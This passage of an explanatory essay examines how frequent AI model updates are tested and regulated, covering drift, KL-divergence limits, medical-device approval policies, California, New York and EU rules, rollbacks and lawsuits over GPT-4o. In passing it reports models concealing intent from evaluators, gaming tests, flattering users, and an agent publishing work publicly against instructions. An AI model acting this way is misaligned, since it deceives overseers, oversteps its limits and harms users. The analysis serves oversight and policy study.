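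- **Slow effects on a person.** The new model writes one answer in a conversation that the old model has shaped. The simulation does not show what happens after the new model has agreed with someone fifty times, or what that person does next. In early experiments, simulating more of the conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but it might matter more for behaviour that builds up gradually.
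- **Concealment.** Some checks rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal what it intends. METR warns that, as developers keep training and revising models, they could end up with ones that are better at evading detection. It says that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Testing only at release would not be enough even without these gaps. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a version was in use than from one version to the next, although the largest changes came with new versions. Users may have started asking different things, or OpenAI may have caused some of the variation by editing the system prompt. Either way, OpenAI would have missed it by testing only on launch day.

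### A model that never stops changing

All these tests depend on a model staying the same for long enough to be worth testing. Today's assistants may look up notes about a user during a conversation, but their parameters stay fixed until the developer trains and releases another version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if the parameters changed continuously during use, which researchers call *continual learning*.

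The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses to help with hacking, and most of them are security professionals with good reasons. The assistant gradually learns to give in when people object. After six months it helps criminals too, although nobody attacked it or decided to change its rules. The original test result was correct, but it no longer applies because the model has changed.

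Outside evaluation would become especially difficult if a model learned continuously. If a team spent eight days testing a fixed copy, the live model would have had eight more days of learning by the time the team finished. If the team tested the live model instead, the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

The article suggests limiting how far a model may change from its tested state before it must be evaluated again. Developers could also log what the model learns, or keep the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that change. Regulators could monitor the model continuously instead of approving it once. None of these ideas is fully developed, and researchers do not yet know how to isolate the safety training inside a language model. The article also says that leading models do not yet use continual learning at scale and may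 not for some time.

A simpler but slower option is for a developer to let a private copy of the model learn during the day, save it each night, and give users the new version only after it passes the tests. The developer would again have a fixed version to test, but would have at most 24 hours to test each one if it wanted to release daily.

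## Can many small updates add up to a large unexamined change?

Even a developer that tests a new version of its model every night can miss a slow decline if it compares each version only with the one before. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 on a safety test, and the developer accepts any update that scores at most 1 point less than the version it replaces. The first update may score 89, the second 88 and the twelfth 78. Every update has passed, and the model has lost 12 points. If the developer had compared every update with the original version instead, it would have rejected any that scored below 89.

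Drift is the cumulative change in a model's behaviour over a series of updates. If each version may score up to t points lower than the one before it, n updates can lower the score by n × t points in total. A developer that releases twelve times a year is therefore allowed six times as much loss per year as one that releases twice. If every version is instead compared with the same fixed reference, the total loss allowed is t points, however often the developer releases.

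The developer can't reject every update that scores lower, because a new version that is just as good as the old one will still score lower about half the time. Cutting the tolerance to a twelfth of a point would keep the yearly total to 1 point, but few tests are that precise. If 4% of answers go from right to wrong in an update and 4% go the other way, a test needs about 3,000 questions to measure the difference to within 1 point, and about 440,000 to measure it to within a twelfth of a point. A test with a few hundred questions could detect a 12-point loss over the year if somebody compared December's version with January's.

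### Bio-creep

Drug regulators faced this problem earlier. A company can test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each later drug is tested the same way against the one before it, the approved drugs may gradually get worse, which statisticians call *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) investigated whether the same could happen to medical software that learns from data.

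Until 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, and every later change needed a separate review. That year, it proposed that manufacturers describe their planned changes in advance, along with a procedure for checking them. Once the FDA had accepted both, a manufacturer could release any change that passed the procedure. The proposal did not specify how to determine whether a change passed, so Feng and colleagues compared six possible policies in simulations.

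The simulated software classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its *sensitivity* is the share of ill patients it correctly identifies as ill, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy. The company regularly proposes a new version, which the policy evaluates on newly collected patient data. An update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and lowers neither by more than 5 points.

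Two updates that each satisfy this rule can together make the software worse on both measures. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% in its maker's evaluation. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update passes when compared with the version before it, but sensitivity is now 85.75% and specificity 87.75%, both 1.25 points lower than at the start.

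One simulation used steps of exactly this size. The table shows the average sensitivity results from three simulations, and the specificity results were nearly identical.

| Policy | What it requires of an update | Slowly worsening proposals: sensitivity at the end | Rising and falling proposals: sensitivity over the whole run | Large improvements: sensitivity over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
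| Fixed | Accepts no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | Accepts every update | No better than guessing | 76.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first version | 77.9% | 76.6% | 77.9% |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with all approved versions, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
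| BABR | As BAC, but with a higher limit after proven improvements | 77.7% | 78.7% | 75.7% |

Reset, which uses a moving reference, lost about 7 points on both measures after approving about nine changes. Baseline, which uses a fixed reference, lost about 1 point.

Baseline did worse in the second simulation, in which the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. When the first decline began, the software was much better than the first version, so an update could be far worse than the version in use and still pass. Baseline approved about 42 changes, many of them bad, and did little better than accepting everything. Reset did best in this simulation, so a moving reference doesn't always lead to decline.

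Refusing all updates avoids bio-creep but can do far more harm. In another simulation, the company kept retraining its software on a growing set of patients. The original version identified 57.4% of ill patients, while the updated software ended at about 95% under every policy that allowed updates. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* makes a similar criticism of regulators in China and Japan, which tend to approve only locked versions. The manufacturer has to apply again to make a significant improvement, and the slow process also delays corrections.

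### A budget for mistakes

Even if a developer compares each update with the right version, some bad updates will pass by luck when it runs many tests. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates and the developer submits fifteen bad updates, 0.75 will get through on average.

BAC, short for "bad approval count", limits the total number of bad approvals. In the simulations, Feng and colleagues allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of fifteen rounds. If that allowance is spread evenly over fifteen updates, each test can have at most a 1.3% chance of approving a bad one. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and the company gets that part back when the test drops out of the window. An update also counts as bad if it is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so the tests also check for small losses that add up over several updates.

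The limit applies only within each window, so over ten successive windows the policy could still approve two bad updates on average. A window that never ended would give a permanent guarantee, but the company would never get any of its allowance back and could eventually approve almost nothing.

BABR limits bad approvals in proportion to proven improvements, so a company is allowed more bad approvals when its updates make the software better. With the same limit of 0.2, a company that proves four improvements within a window may make one bad approval on average. BABR counts improvements instead of approvals because a company could otherwise earn a larger allowance by switching back and forth between two versions that each pass against the other.

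These limits work only if the relative performance of versions stays roughly constant over time. Feng and colleagues also simulated changing conditions in which a worse version sometimes looked better for a while. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for software that the company had never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for policies that still control errors when the patients or the data change.

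Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, while an automatic policy approves updates in between. An AI developer could similarly update its model every month and compare it thoroughly with a much older version once or twice a year. But the medical simulations had only two measures and a right answer for every patient. An assistant has far more behaviours to protect, and comparing it with an older version helps only with those the developer tests. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so comparing successive GPT-4o versions with an older one would not have revealed it.

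### Measuring the size of a step

A developer might instead try to limit how much the whole model changes, whether or not it has a test for each behaviour. The usual measure is *KL divergence* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which indicates how far two versions differ in the probabilities they give to possible outputs. If P is the new version and Q the old one, it is

KL(P‖Q) = the average of log P(x) − log Q(x), for outputs x written by P

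KL divergence is zero if the two versions are identical and large if the new version often writes things the old one would almost never have written. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that it is not a true measure of distance, partly because swapping the two versions in the calculation can change the result. The lecture adds that a very large value during training usually means a bug or a broken model.

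Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of its answers, and an update raises this to 21% and changes nothing else. The KL divergence between the two versions is about 0.0003, using natural logarithms. If twelve such updates each add one percentage point, the rate reaches 32%, and the divergence between the first version and the last is about 0.04, roughly 130 times that of the first update. This is because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. A limit on the divergence of each update is therefore even weaker against drift than a limit on how much each update can lower a test score.

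Developers already limit step size during training. *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* traces the history of these limits. Trust region policy optimization (2015) kept each training step within a set KL divergence of the current *policy*, meaning the way the model chooses its outputs. Proximal policy optimization (2017) replaced this with a simpler limit on how much the probabilities could change in one step. Both use a moving reference, like Reset in the medical simulations. A method from 2024 also penalises divergence from a separate reference model, which can stop many small steps from taking the model too far.

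### Can an unsafe model be close to a safe one?

In 2022 John Schulman and another commenter debated such limits in the comments on "AGI Ruin", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky that lists reasons to expect very powerful AI to kill everyone. Schulman had led the development of both the 2015 and the 2017 training methods. He co-founded OpenAI and was its head of post-training by 2024, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024).

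Schulman thought it much safer to increase an AI system's independence and the stakes of its work a little at a time than to give it an unprecedented and dangerous task. He suggested that one way to do this was to gradually increase the KL divergence from a policy known to be safe.

The other writer, who posts as Vaniver, agreed that small steps would be safer but wasn't sure they would always be possible. For example, a model learning to multiply might memorise more and more answers and then suddenly learn the general method. Vaniver also doubted that a KL limit would keep a model safe. It might work against random changes, but not against a search for a particular result. Every safe policy may have an unsafe one within any reasonable distance, because the danger can lie in a small part of what the model does.

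For example, suppose an update changes a model's behaviour in only one conversation in a million. In those conversations, the old version gave a disastrous answer one time in a billion, and the new version always gives it. The KL divergence between the two versions is about 21 in those conversations, but only 0.00002 when averaged over all conversations. That average is about a fifteenth of the divergence from making the model flatter people in 21% of answers instead of 20%. Yet an assistant with 700 million conversations a day would give 700 disastrous answers daily.

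Vaniver is right that a low KL divergence cannot prove an update is safe, whether the developer measures from the previous version or from a fixed one. But Schulman claimed only that small steps are safer than large ones, which is still plausible because a random change is unlikely to affect exactly the conversation where it would do harm. Ordinary updates fall somewhere between Vaniver's two cases. Reinforcement learning does search for a particular result, higher reward, so the danger depends on whether the reward favours something harmful.

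*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) calls KL limits a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic behaviour, but argues that they do not prevent it reliably. A comment on the history of training methods suggests that they mostly keep individual sentences sounding natural and do little to restrain a model's longer plans. A model could still cheat at its task while explaining itself in good English. Developers can therefore treat a high KL divergence as a reason to investigate an update they expected to be minor, but they still need to run the safety tests when it is low.

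### Improvements accumulate too

Defenders of frequent updates can reply that the 12-point loss is a worst case, which happens only if every update is as bad as the rule allows. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 1 point, the typical change after twelve updates is about 3.5 points (the square root of 12), and it is as likely to be a gain as a loss. If most updates are improvements, the model gets steadily better. Losses add up mainly when the same pressure acts on every update, as when a developer keeps rewarding answers that users like.

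Defenders of frequent updates can also point out that a developer with one release a year can make the same total change in a single jump. But the annual developer's previous version is a year old, so a simple comparison with it will reveal a 12-point loss. The monthly developer can get the same protection by keeping the version from a year ago and testing against it too, which adds one set of tests per update. The danger of unnoticed drift depends more on which version a developer tests against than on how often it updates, though a bad choice does more harm when updates are frequent.

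People may also pay less attention to a small step. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* makes this argument about AI progress as a whole. Where there is a clear threshold, such as switching on a particle collider, researchers know when to stop and assess the danger. If AI abilities grow slowly, researchers may take each step without a careful assessment. The essay calls this a guess based on very few examples, and adds that slow progress also lets people experiment with weaker systems first. A developer could create a threshold by requiring a full review whenever a model has changed by a set amount since the last fully reviewed version.

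### When to replace the reference

A fixed reference is out of date once the developer would no longer accept a return to it, as the rising and falling proposals in the medical simulations show. If a model's score has risen from 70 to 90, a rule that lets updates score 1 point below the original still permits a 69. The developer can avoid this by raising the minimum whenever a new version is clearly better. To prevent drift, it should not lower the minimum just because a slightly worse version has passed.

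If the minimum score for each behaviour rises to the highest score so far, a model with hundreds of scores will rarely meet every minimum, because those highest scores are partly luck. The developer would have to decide which behaviours must never get worse and which may get worse in exchange for improvements elsewhere.

The reference also becomes less useful when people start using the model for different things. A version that could only chat is a poor standard for one that books flights, because there is no record of how the older version behaves when booking them. Its answers about current events go out of date, and a developer would not want later versions to repeat them. The reference may also have been faulty from the start. Comparing later models with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o would have made its level of flattery look acceptable.

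According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical regulator requires a manufacturer that retrains its software on new data to compare the result with the last registered version. A statistically significant difference in performance makes the change major, and a major change needs a new review. Otherwise the manufacturer can manage the change itself, and the registered version remains the reference for the next update. Minor changes therefore can't add up to a large one without triggering a review, as long as the test is sensitive enough to detect the combined change.

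That condition is a weakness because small tests can miss real differences. If the old and new versions each classify a separate set of 1,000 scans and are right about 90% of the time, a difference of less than about 2.6 percentage points is not statistically significant. With 10,000 scans each, the threshold falls to about 0.8 points. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid reviews would have a reason to use the smaller test, so the regulator also needs to set a minimum test size.

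Reports on AI assistant updates are most informative when they compare the new version with both the previous version and an older reference. The two comparisons can give conflicting results, as they did for the late October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna.

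## Who is accountable for a stream of small updates?

A developer can see how far its model has drifted by comparing each version with an older one. People outside the company can see this only if the developer publishes the comparison or a regulator obtains it. Accountability here means that someone outside the company can learn that a model changed, what changed, who approved the change and on what evidence.

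When OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, the public could learn very little about what had changed, what the tests had shown, or who had decided to launch it. A week later OpenAI voluntarily published a detailed explanation of the changes and test results, but it said only that "we" had decided to launch. Lawmakers have since made some disclosures compulsory, and each law has its own criteria for which updates count.

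### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The report can be short, and a system card is enough if it contains the required information. It must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

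SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a report. The developer therefore writes its own test, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define that phrase either.

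An update like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025 would probably not need a report. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model, so outsiders can't check whether it was above the threshold. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle, so it probably wouldn't have called the change substantial under a rule of its own.

SB 53 would not have required even a full report to mention flattery. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition does not cover a model that persuades a thousand people, one at a time, to stop taking their medicine.

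The law's new whistleblower protections are similarly narrow. They cover employees who deal with the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a death caused by losing control of a model. They would probably not have covered the testers who said the April version's behaviour felt slightly off.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether developers must report two common kinds of change. Giving people a model mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as releasing it, so a developer could argue that an A/B test needs no report. An edit to the system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it may not count as producing a modified version of the model, even though new instructions were enough to make Grok praise Hitler.

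Another California law covers more systems but requires less. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), developers must post documentation about their training data when they release a generative AI system or substantially modify one. The April update used fresher data, so this rule might have applied if it had been in force. But a description of the data would not have shown that the model had become more flattering.

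According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing threshold, undefined phrase and list of contents for the report, so the April update would probably have escaped it too. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts with a new office in the state's financial regulator. They must renew it if that information changes materially, but a change to a model would not trigger a renewal.

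The new office may matter more than the wording of the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the office can add reporting or publication requirements by rule. The office might therefore be able to require notice of smaller updates without waiting for legislators.

Neither California nor New York makes developers hire an outside auditor. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum to $1 million per violation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

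Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue. Arizona's attorney general therefore could not rely on either law when suing OpenAI in October 2026 over features that allegedly made ChatGPT flatter people. Such a lawsuit may still make internal records about an update public, but usually long after people have stopped using that version.

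### The European Union

Obligations under the European Union's AI Act depend less on whether a version counts as new. The regulator presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers of such models must evaluate them, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

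These duties continue after release. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its initial large training run and to include everything the developer does to the model afterwards. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes from this that further development by the original developer never creates a new model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

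An update like April's would therefore not count as a new model, but the developer would still have to keep the model's technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the Commission's AI Office, though not to the public. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that companies that sign the EU's voluntary code must keep this documentation for at least ten years.

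The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to running quick tests at "trigger points" that they choose themselves, such as a date, a stage of development or a change in who has access. They carry out a full risk assessment before a model first goes on the market, and must repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined their case that the risks are acceptable (Measure 7.6). One of the measure's examples is new post-training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment and update its safety report to the AI Office before releasing the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

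It is doubtful that the April update would have met this test. The model's behaviour changed materially, but OpenAI expected a subtle change and had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could have claimed it had no grounds for a new assessment. By the time the grounds were obvious, the company was already withdrawing the update. The American laws have the same weakness if a developer judges an update by what it intended the update to do. Developers are least likely to give advance notice of changes they did not expect, which are the changes outsiders most need to hear about.

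| Rule | Models covered | Which updates count | What the public gets | An update like April 2025's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's training data law | Generative AI | "Substantial modification" | Information about training data | Possibly |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | "Substantially modified", as the developer defines it | A report at release; large developers add catastrophic risks | Probably not |
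| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and code | Over 10²⁵ operations, for the strictest duties | Material change in risk, plus periodic reports | Little; the AI Office can get the documents | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's promise of May 2025 | ChatGPT's models | All, even "subtle" ones | An announcement with known limitations | Yes |

OpenAI's promise covers the most updates, and its October 2026 addendum on GPT-6 Luna shows how useful such a disclosure can be. But neither American law requires OpenAI to keep that promise. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework, so a developer could play down an increase in flattery in a release note without breaking the law.

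### Can a developer split a large change?

If only substantial updates need a report, a developer can avoid reporting a large change by dividing it into smaller updates that each stay below the threshold. Suppose a developer's framework requires a report when an update changes more than 10% of answers on a fixed set of questions. The developer makes twelve updates in a year, each of which changes a different 4% of the answers. By the end of the year, 48% of the answers have changed, and the developer has not had to publish a report.

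As with drift, the result depends on which version the developer compares each update with. If it had to use the last version it reported on, the difference would be 8% after two updates and 12% after three, so the third update would need a report. The developer would file four reports over the year.

SB 53 refers to a modified version of "an existing frontier model" without specifying which version to compare it with, so a developer could choose last month's. Legislators could fix this by requiring comparison with the last reported version. The state must review the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the criteria, which include whether outsiders can check who the law covers. The review doesn't have to cover anything else, so it may never address this problem.

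A developer cannot avoid the computing threshold by splitting training into small updates, because both American laws add later training to the original total. If the first training run uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations and each update uses 3 × 10²⁴, the fourth update takes the total past 10²⁶.

The EU's lifecycle rule removes another reason to split a large update into small ones. If further training never creates a new model, a developer gains nothing by keeping each step too small to count as one. The drawback is that a developer could heavily retrain an old model and launch it under a new name, and it would still legally be the same model. It would need a new full assessment only if the change was material or a periodic report was due.

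A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers report seeing institutions use fairly small data sets and far less computing power than that to rapidly change what open models could do. A company could make such a change in a single update and stay below the limit.

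Periodic reports are a simpler defence because they are due on set dates, whatever the size of each change. In the example, a report every six months would show six updates as one change of 24%. But a fault could last for months before it appeared in a report, and the EU's reports go to the AI Office rather than the public. California also requires periodic reports, but their scope is much narrower. Every three months, large developers normally send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

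Regulators can also demand records between reports. The AI Office can ask for current documentation, and Samwald and colleagues require signatories to give it their unredacted risk framework within five working days of confirming it. A developer that split up a change to avoid scrutiny might leave internal plans showing that the steps belonged together. That risk deters deliberate evasion, but the power to demand records does little about an update that the regulator doesn't know about and has no reason to investigate.

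Dividing a change into steps is also what defenders of small updates recommend. A rule that treated every series of steps as evasion would push developers back towards large releases. Requiring developers to report on the combined change would still let them take small steps.

### Approval in advance for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get approval for a series of updates before making any of them by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-based devices in December 2024.

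The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the results an update must achieve before release. The plan also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Updates that follow an authorised plan don't need a new application, but significant changes outside it generally do.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. Its plan lets it retrain the software on images from new makes of scanner, provided that each version finds at least 87% of blockages and correctly clears at least 89% of healthy patients in a test on 2,000 scans. A version that finds 86% fails, even if the previous version found only 86.5% in the same test. The company can release a version that passes immediately. If it wants the software to detect bleeding as well, it has to apply again, because the FDA has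 not reviewed that use.

This arrangement resolves most questions about accountability. An outside body has agreed in advance what may change and what evidence is good enough, and the maker's records show whether it kept to the plan. Because the minimum scores are fixed, small losses can't add up to a result below the minimum unless the tests contain errors.

An assistant is harder to fit into such a plan because its uses are not fixed. People ask ChatGPT about medicines, divorces and computer code, so no developer could list and test every use. Approving "changes of tone" in advance would not be enough either, because training a model to sound warmer may also change its medical advice.

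A plan for an assistant would therefore have to limit changes in behaviour as well as the kinds of edit allowed. It could set minimum scores for health advice, self-harm, flattery and the treatment of teenagers, and a maximum share of answers that may change before the next full review. It could also limit how many people receive an update first and name the person who approves each release. If such a plan had let health scores fall by at most one point, OpenAI would have had to ask for an exception to release the late October update to GPT-6 Luna.

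The same plan might not have stopped the April 2025 update. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy at the time, so a plan from early 2025 would probably have set no limit on it. The update could have passed every test, and the company could have defended the launch by citing the regulator's approval. The plan would have helped more if it had allowed the testers' doubts to block a release, or had required anyone who overruled them to sign a written explanation.

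SB 53's framework already resembles part of a change control plan. The developer publishes its plan for handling changes and has to follow it. The main difference is that no regulator has to approve the framework first. To review an assistant's framework properly, a regulator would need staff who could judge whether the proposed tests were good enough, and would have to revise the limits as people found new uses for the model.

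### Do major releases leave a better record?

Critics of frequent updates can argue that it is easier to hold a company accountable for a major release than for many small ones. A major release has a name and a date, it usually comes with a system card, and journalists and researchers examine it. An outsider can read two long reports a year, but probably not twenty-four.

This is a good argument about whether people learn that a model has changed, but it is weaker on evidence and approval. The company writes the system card and can publish it at release, so outsiders have no chance to object first. Internal approval of a large change may also be a formality, as with the British financial firms whose review boards approved more than 90% of major changes. A launch also combines so many changes that its report may not show which of them made the model worse.

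Applying the full launch procedure to every update would also cause harm by delaying updates that fix existing problems. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers a day to people in distress, and an update would cut this to 300. If approval takes four weeks, the delay results in 19,600 more harmful answers. If nineteen of every twenty updates are fixes like this one and the other is harmful, delaying the fixes results in about 372,000 more harmful answers. Approval then reduces harm overall only if blocking the bad update prevents more harmful answers than that.

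If a bad update went to 200 million people a day and gave one in a thousand of them a harmful answer, it would give more than 372,000 harmful answers within two days. If it went to only 1% of those people at first, reaching that number would take more than six months. Approval in advance is therefore most valuable when a developer releases to everyone at once, and a developer that starts with a small audience and monitors the results closely has a better case for a lighter procedure.

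A demanding approval process can also make releases larger. If every application takes a month and a lot of staff time, a developer has a reason to save up changes and submit them together, which makes faults harder to trace.

Requiring developers to record each update when they release it would be much less burdensome than requiring them to get permission beforehand. For most updates, the developer could publish a short entry with the test results, known regressions, the name of the person who approved the release and a comparison with the last fully reviewed version. Changes that went beyond agreed limits could still need outside review. For an urgent fix, the developer could release first and file the entry within 72 hours, the time New York allows for reporting a critical safety incident. Developers might be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent, but the regulator could track how often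 each one used the exception.

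## What if a release cannot be undone?

A rule that lets a developer release an urgent update first and report it within 72 hours depends on the developer still being able to fix mistakes on the third day. The case for small updates similarly depends on rollbacks to limit the harm from mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI needed only about a day to return its users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. But a rollback only changes the model's future answers, and some people will already have acted on the earlier ones.

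### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose a faulty update gives bad advice about work or money to 10,000 people a day. Of these, 5% act on it, and one in ten of those does something irreversible, such as resigning from a job. If the developer withdraws the update after four days, 200 people will already have done so, compared with 100 if it withdraws the update after two.

Removing a version can also hurt people who have come to rely on it, as the complaints about losing GPT-4o showed. People usually take weeks or months to become that attached, so withdrawing a faulty version is easier if the developer finds the fault early.

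Agents add another difficulty because they act on the world themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that had published its work on a public code-sharing site, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but people competing on the same problem had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by a model from Anthropic. The work was harmless, but OpenAI could not have undone its release if it had been dangerous.

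A developer that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, cannot recall the model. Frequent releases may still make faults easier to trace, but rollback is no longer an argument for them. Keeping the weights private gives only partial control, because other companies can train their own models on the model's answers. Those models keep what they learned even after the developer withdraws the original.

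### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). More suits followed, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped twelve of them for joint handling. Lawyers for some of the plaintiffs say in Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o.

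The plaintiffs who asked for the grouping allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make people dependent, by giving it a memory for intimate details, humanlike manners and a stronger tendency to flatter. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar claim about a woman who died by suicide, alleging that GPT-4o's false appearance of empathy and knowledge led her to trust it when she should not have.

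In two of the suits, parents blame a change of model. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one in which the parents of a 23-year-old allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. In the other, the parents of a teenager who died of an overdose allege that GPT-4o gave him direct guidance on drug use. Earlier versions had sometimes refused such questions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. If that is right, a major release introduced a grave regression.

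It would be harder to show that one of the later updates to GPT-4o caused the harm. The plaintiffs describe their cases as involving the same version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year without changing its name. To find out whether an update had made the model more dangerous, a court would have to match each conversation to the version in use that day.

A suit filed on 27 October 2026 shows the limits of withdrawing a model. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o planned how she would come off her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that she died on 12 February 2026 and that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next day. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models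 are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). If the allegations are true, removing the model a week earlier might not have saved her, because she already had the plan.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the attorneys general who sued in October mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse the company of rushing from one model release to the next with too little safety testing, which is close to the critics' case against frequent releases.

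The courts have established very little so far. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, and said in a court filing that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself to continue alongside a similar state case (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026)). The judge ruled on whether the two cases overlapped too much and did not decide whether GPT-4o had caused the deaths.

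The grouped cases were still at an early stage in August, when a judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The basis for suing is also in dispute. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI was arguing in a separate case in October that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one.

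### When people have learned the old version's mistakes

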